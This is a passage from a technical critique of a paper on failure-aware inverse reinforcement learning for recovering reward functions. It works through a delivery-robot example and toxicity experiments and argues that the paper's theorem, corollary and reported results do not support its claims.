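The base head learns from every pair, and the correction head learns from the flagged ones. In the paper's equations, each head is a weighted sum of the same features. Their total is also a weighted sum of those features, so adding the correction head can change how training arrives at a reward but not which rewards the model can represent.

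Patel and colleagues use two losses:

max-margin loss = max(0, M − Δ)

maximum-entropy loss = ln(1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

The max-margin loss stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches M. The maximum-entropy loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a temperature τ, where a lower τ means assuming less noise.

The algorithm can flag pairs in two ways. One is to flag any pair whose margin is at or below a threshold γ. The other requires a separate label for each output, such as +1 for non-toxic and −1 for toxic, and flags a pair if the reward of either output has the wrong sign. (For the worse output, the printed algorithm has this test backwards, which looks like a slip.)

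Flagged pairs then face a stricter version of the loss, with a larger margin, a lower temperature or a greater weight. The combined loss is:

loss = base loss on all pairs + λ × stricter loss on flagged pairs + (λ/2) × ‖w‖²

Here w denotes the correction head's weights, and the last term keeps them small. In the experiments, λ started at 10 and decayed exponentially, so flagged pairs mattered most early in training.

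Patel and colleagues describe a schedule that deals with clear errors first and subtle ones later. It would start with a low margin threshold, which flags only badly misordered pairs, and raise it to include near ties. But in the experiments that flagged pairs by margin, they reduced the share flagged from 20 per cent to zero over 100 rounds. If these were the pairs with the lowest margins, the schedule ran in the opposite direction, because the most badly misordered pairs would have stayed flagged longest.

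### Corrections for the delivery robot

The weights (2, 0.7, −1) put all six pairs of the robot's runs in the right order, but B beats C by only 0.72. Suppose the algorithm ordinarily requires a margin of 0.4, which every pair already meets, but flags pairs with margins of 0.75 or less and requires 1.6 from them. It then flags B and C. Their features differ by (1, −0.4, 1), and a correction that adds half this difference to the weights changes them to (2.5, 0.5, −0.5).

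This reduces the mistaken reward for extra steps, but it also reduces the penalty for a broken vase, so A now beats B by only 0.7. The algorithm flags A and B and adds half of (0, 0.4, −1). The weights become (2.5, 0.7, −1), and every pair's margin now meets the threshold. But the weight on steps is back where it started, and 50 steps of wandering still earn 3.5, more than run A's 3.2, because extra emphasis on a pair can't add information that the four runs lack.

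The algorithm can also move the weights away from the correct values. The manager only slightly prefers A to B and C to D, so under the manager's own weights, (3, −1, −1), A beats B by 0.6 and C beats D by 0.4. The algorithm would flag both pairs, and one correction for each would change the weights to (3, −0.5, −2). A robot trained on the new weights would walk up to 40 extra steps to save a vase, while the manager would accept at most 10.

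### What the theorem proves

Patel and colleagues present a theorem that flagged pairs shrink the set of possible rewards, and they conclude that this makes the inferred reward less ambiguous. The proof for the max-margin loss is that any weights that give a flagged pair the larger margin also give it the ordinary one, so the stricter requirement can only remove rewards from the set.

The rewards it removes are mostly harmless duplicates. Multiplying (2, 0.7, −1) by 2.5 gives (5, 1.75, −2.5), which raises the margin between B and C from 0.72 to 1.8. The new weights meet the stricter requirement but lead to exactly the same behaviour, including the lingering. An investigator can scale up any reward that gives every pair a positive margin until it satisfies whatever margins the algorithm demands. The theorem therefore excludes small weights, but it doesn't exclude any direction in which the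 weights could point. The paper's own appendix remarks that the size of the margin is arbitrary because the weights can grow with it. (The main text starts from a looser constraint that allows exact ties, and a positive margin does rule those out.)

Limiting the size of the weights would strengthen the theorem. Suppose the square root of the sum of their squares can be at most 3.5. Weights in the direction of (2, 0.7, −1) could then give B and C a margin of at most 1.08, so requiring a margin of 1.6 would exclude those weights. The manager's weights would still be allowed, but so would (3, 0.5, −1), which still rewards long runs. If the algorithm had flagged A and B instead, the same requirement would have excluded the manager's weights. The loss in failure-aware IRL sets no such limit. It penalises only the correction head, so the base head can grow freely, although stopping training early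 may keep it small in practice.

For the maximum-entropy loss, the theorem compares the sets of reward weights whose total loss is below a fixed number. Counting flagged pairs more heavily raises the total loss, so fewer rewards stay below that number. But doubling the loss on every pair would also shrink the set, without changing the best reward.

The appendix also claims that a lower temperature always raises the loss on a flagged pair, but this is true only of misordered pairs. When B beats C by 0.72, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 0.40 to 0.21. The proof therefore fails for correctly ordered near ties, which the method is supposed to flag.

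A corollary in the main text states that variance across training runs and distance from the true reward cannot increase. Neither claim follows from the theorem. Variance can increase because a subset can vary more than the set it came from. Suppose the rewards that fit are spread evenly over a symmetrical triangle, with the vase weight on the horizontal axis and the delivery weight on the vertical axis. A constraint that cuts off the top leaves a strip along the base, where the variance of the vase weight can be almost double that of the whole triangle. The average distance from the true reward can also increase if the constraint removes rewards close to it.

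The appendix restates the corollary for measures that cannot grow when a set shrinks, such as its diameter, and no longer mentions variance. This version is correct that ambiguity cannot increase, but its claim that ambiguity strictly decreases is wrong in general, because without a limit on the weights the diameter is infinite both before and after the set shrinks.

Even a sound theorem might not apply to the final reward. By the last round of the margin-based experiments, the algorithm flagged no pairs, so only the ordinary loss remained. Any benefit must have come from how earlier rounds affected training.

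### The detoxification experiments

The introduction mentions tests in synthetic environments with known rewards, but the paper reports no results from them. Its experiments use four small language models with 135 to 410 million parameters, tuned to be less toxic using a known classifier as the reward. For each model family, Patel and colleagues collected 20,000 pairs of outputs, using prompts likely to provoke toxic text. Their inferred rewards were small neural networks that took a sentence's representation from a separate language model as input, rather than the weighted sums in the theorem.

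The table gives results for Pythia-410M on held-out pairs. The STARC distance compares the inferred scores with the classifier's and ranges from 0 to 2. The figure after ± is the spread across training runs.

| Method | F1 | AUROC | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum-entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Max-margin, flagged by label | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
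| Maximum-entropy, flagged by label | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Max-margin, flagged by margin | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Maximum-entropy, flagged by margin | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

Flagging by margin made the rewards better classifiers but moved them further from the true reward. In the paper's table, it raised the max-margin distance by 24 per cent. The largest reduction from a baseline was 11 per cent, and it came from flagging by label. These figures contradict the paper's text, which reports that flagging by margin had the lowest STARC distance and reduced the error by up to 24 per cent.

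All four failure-aware versions had a wider spread of STARC distances than either baseline. Yet the text also claims that failure-aware IRL varied less between runs, and presents this as evidence for the corollary.

The robot's corrections suggest one way classification could improve while the reward got worse. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but STARC also depends on the gaps between them, and forcing near ties apart distorts those gaps.

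The improvement in classification also held for 10,000 comments written by people. The maximum-entropy version that flagged by margin classified 82 per cent correctly, compared with 77 per cent for the ordinary version. Its advantage was large for obscene comments, where only it was right in 496 cases and only the ordinary version was right in 89, but for threats the figures were 31 and 24.

Patel and colleagues also retrained SmolLM2-360M on the inferred rewards. Its toxicity rate fell to about 6 per cent with failure-aware IRL, 9 per cent with ordinary IRL and 4 per cent with the true reward. This is the best evidence that the method is useful. But Patel and colleagues don't report whether the retrained models still wrote fluently, and one of the models that Bou and colleagues retrained no longer did.

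### When the label is wrong

When a pair is flagged, the reward and the label disagree, and sometimes the label is wrong. In a paired-output audit, even the true log-ratios for the fully tuned delivery robot would misorder about 9 per cent of pairs, and both robots would produce the same run in another 15 per cent. An algorithm that had found the right reward would therefore still flag about a quarter of the data.

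Giving these pairs extra weight biases the inferred reward. The tuned robot produces A while the base robot produces C about 20 times as often as the reverse, and the auditor can tell from this ratio that A's return is 3 higher. If the algorithm flags only the reversed pairs and counts each of them ten times, the ratio drops to 2 to 1 and the inferred difference to 0.7. The decay of λ should limit this bias, but it also limits any benefit from the flagged pairs.

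Preferences collected from people or language-model judges have a similar problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds label errors in widely used data sets, whatever the source of the judgements. It notes that disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, and warns that reward models tend to memorise the errors. Ordinary training tolerates a lot of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising half of the training labels lowered a reward model's average accuracy on one benchmark only from 84 to 76 per cent. Random errors partly cancel out when every pair counts equally, but less so when an algorithm concentrates on the pairs the inferred reward gets wrong.

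Research on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also gives reason for caution. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half the data and classed as difficult the pairs in the other half that those models predicted badly. Leaving out the difficult pairs improved all four language models they tested.

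Mislabelling did not seem to be the main cause, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40 per cent of pairs did not help. Larger models could use more of the difficult data, and the best share of the data to train on rose from 64 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 81 per cent at 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that difficult pairs can exceed a model's capacity. That may also apply to the small networks used in failure-aware IRL.

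Researchers disagree about what to do with difficult pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that pairs with similar ratings harmed DPO but helped when the model learned to imitate the better answer. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) instead gives less weight to pairs whose margins are fragile, since deliberately reversed labels were more common among them. These studies undermine the assumption that a difficult pair deserves more weight, but they don't refute failure-aware IRL, because they measured how well the trained models performed, not whether anyone had recovered the right reward.

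An experiment in the appendix to *Learning from Failures* varied the share of pairs in which tuning turned a toxic output from the base model into a non-toxic one. When such pairs were scarce, failure-aware IRL did no better than the baselines and sometimes slightly worse. As their share rose, it improved faster than the baselines did. An auditor who doesn't know what the tuning was for can't select informative pairs this way.

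An auditor who can read both models' output probabilities can check a flagged pair before giving it more weight. Suppose the tuned robot produced C and the base robot produced B. The log-ratios are −1.33 for C and 1.07 for B, so training made B more likely and C less likely, and the pair arose by chance. Without the probabilities, the auditor could draw many more outputs from both models for the same prompt and see whether the pattern persists.

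### Flagging by label

The two versions that moved closer to the true reward both used toxicity labels, which can protect the fitting from some chance pairs. If the tuned model happens to write the more toxic output and the reward correctly scores it as toxic, flagging by margin treats the pair as an error, but flagging by label can avoid this.

But this is no longer inference from behaviour alone. The label test depends on whether a reward is above or below zero, which no number of comparisons can determine. The auditor must also decide which labels to collect, and choosing toxicity labels assumes that toxicity is what the tuning changed. According to the paper's abstract, the method works without external classifiers or supervision, but that is true only of the versions that flag by margin, whose STARC distances were worse than the baselines'.

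Using labels would be reasonable in an audit that tests a specific suspicion, such as whether tuning taught a model to avoid toxic text. But an auditor with a toxicity classifier could answer much of that question more simply by comparing how often the two models write toxic text.
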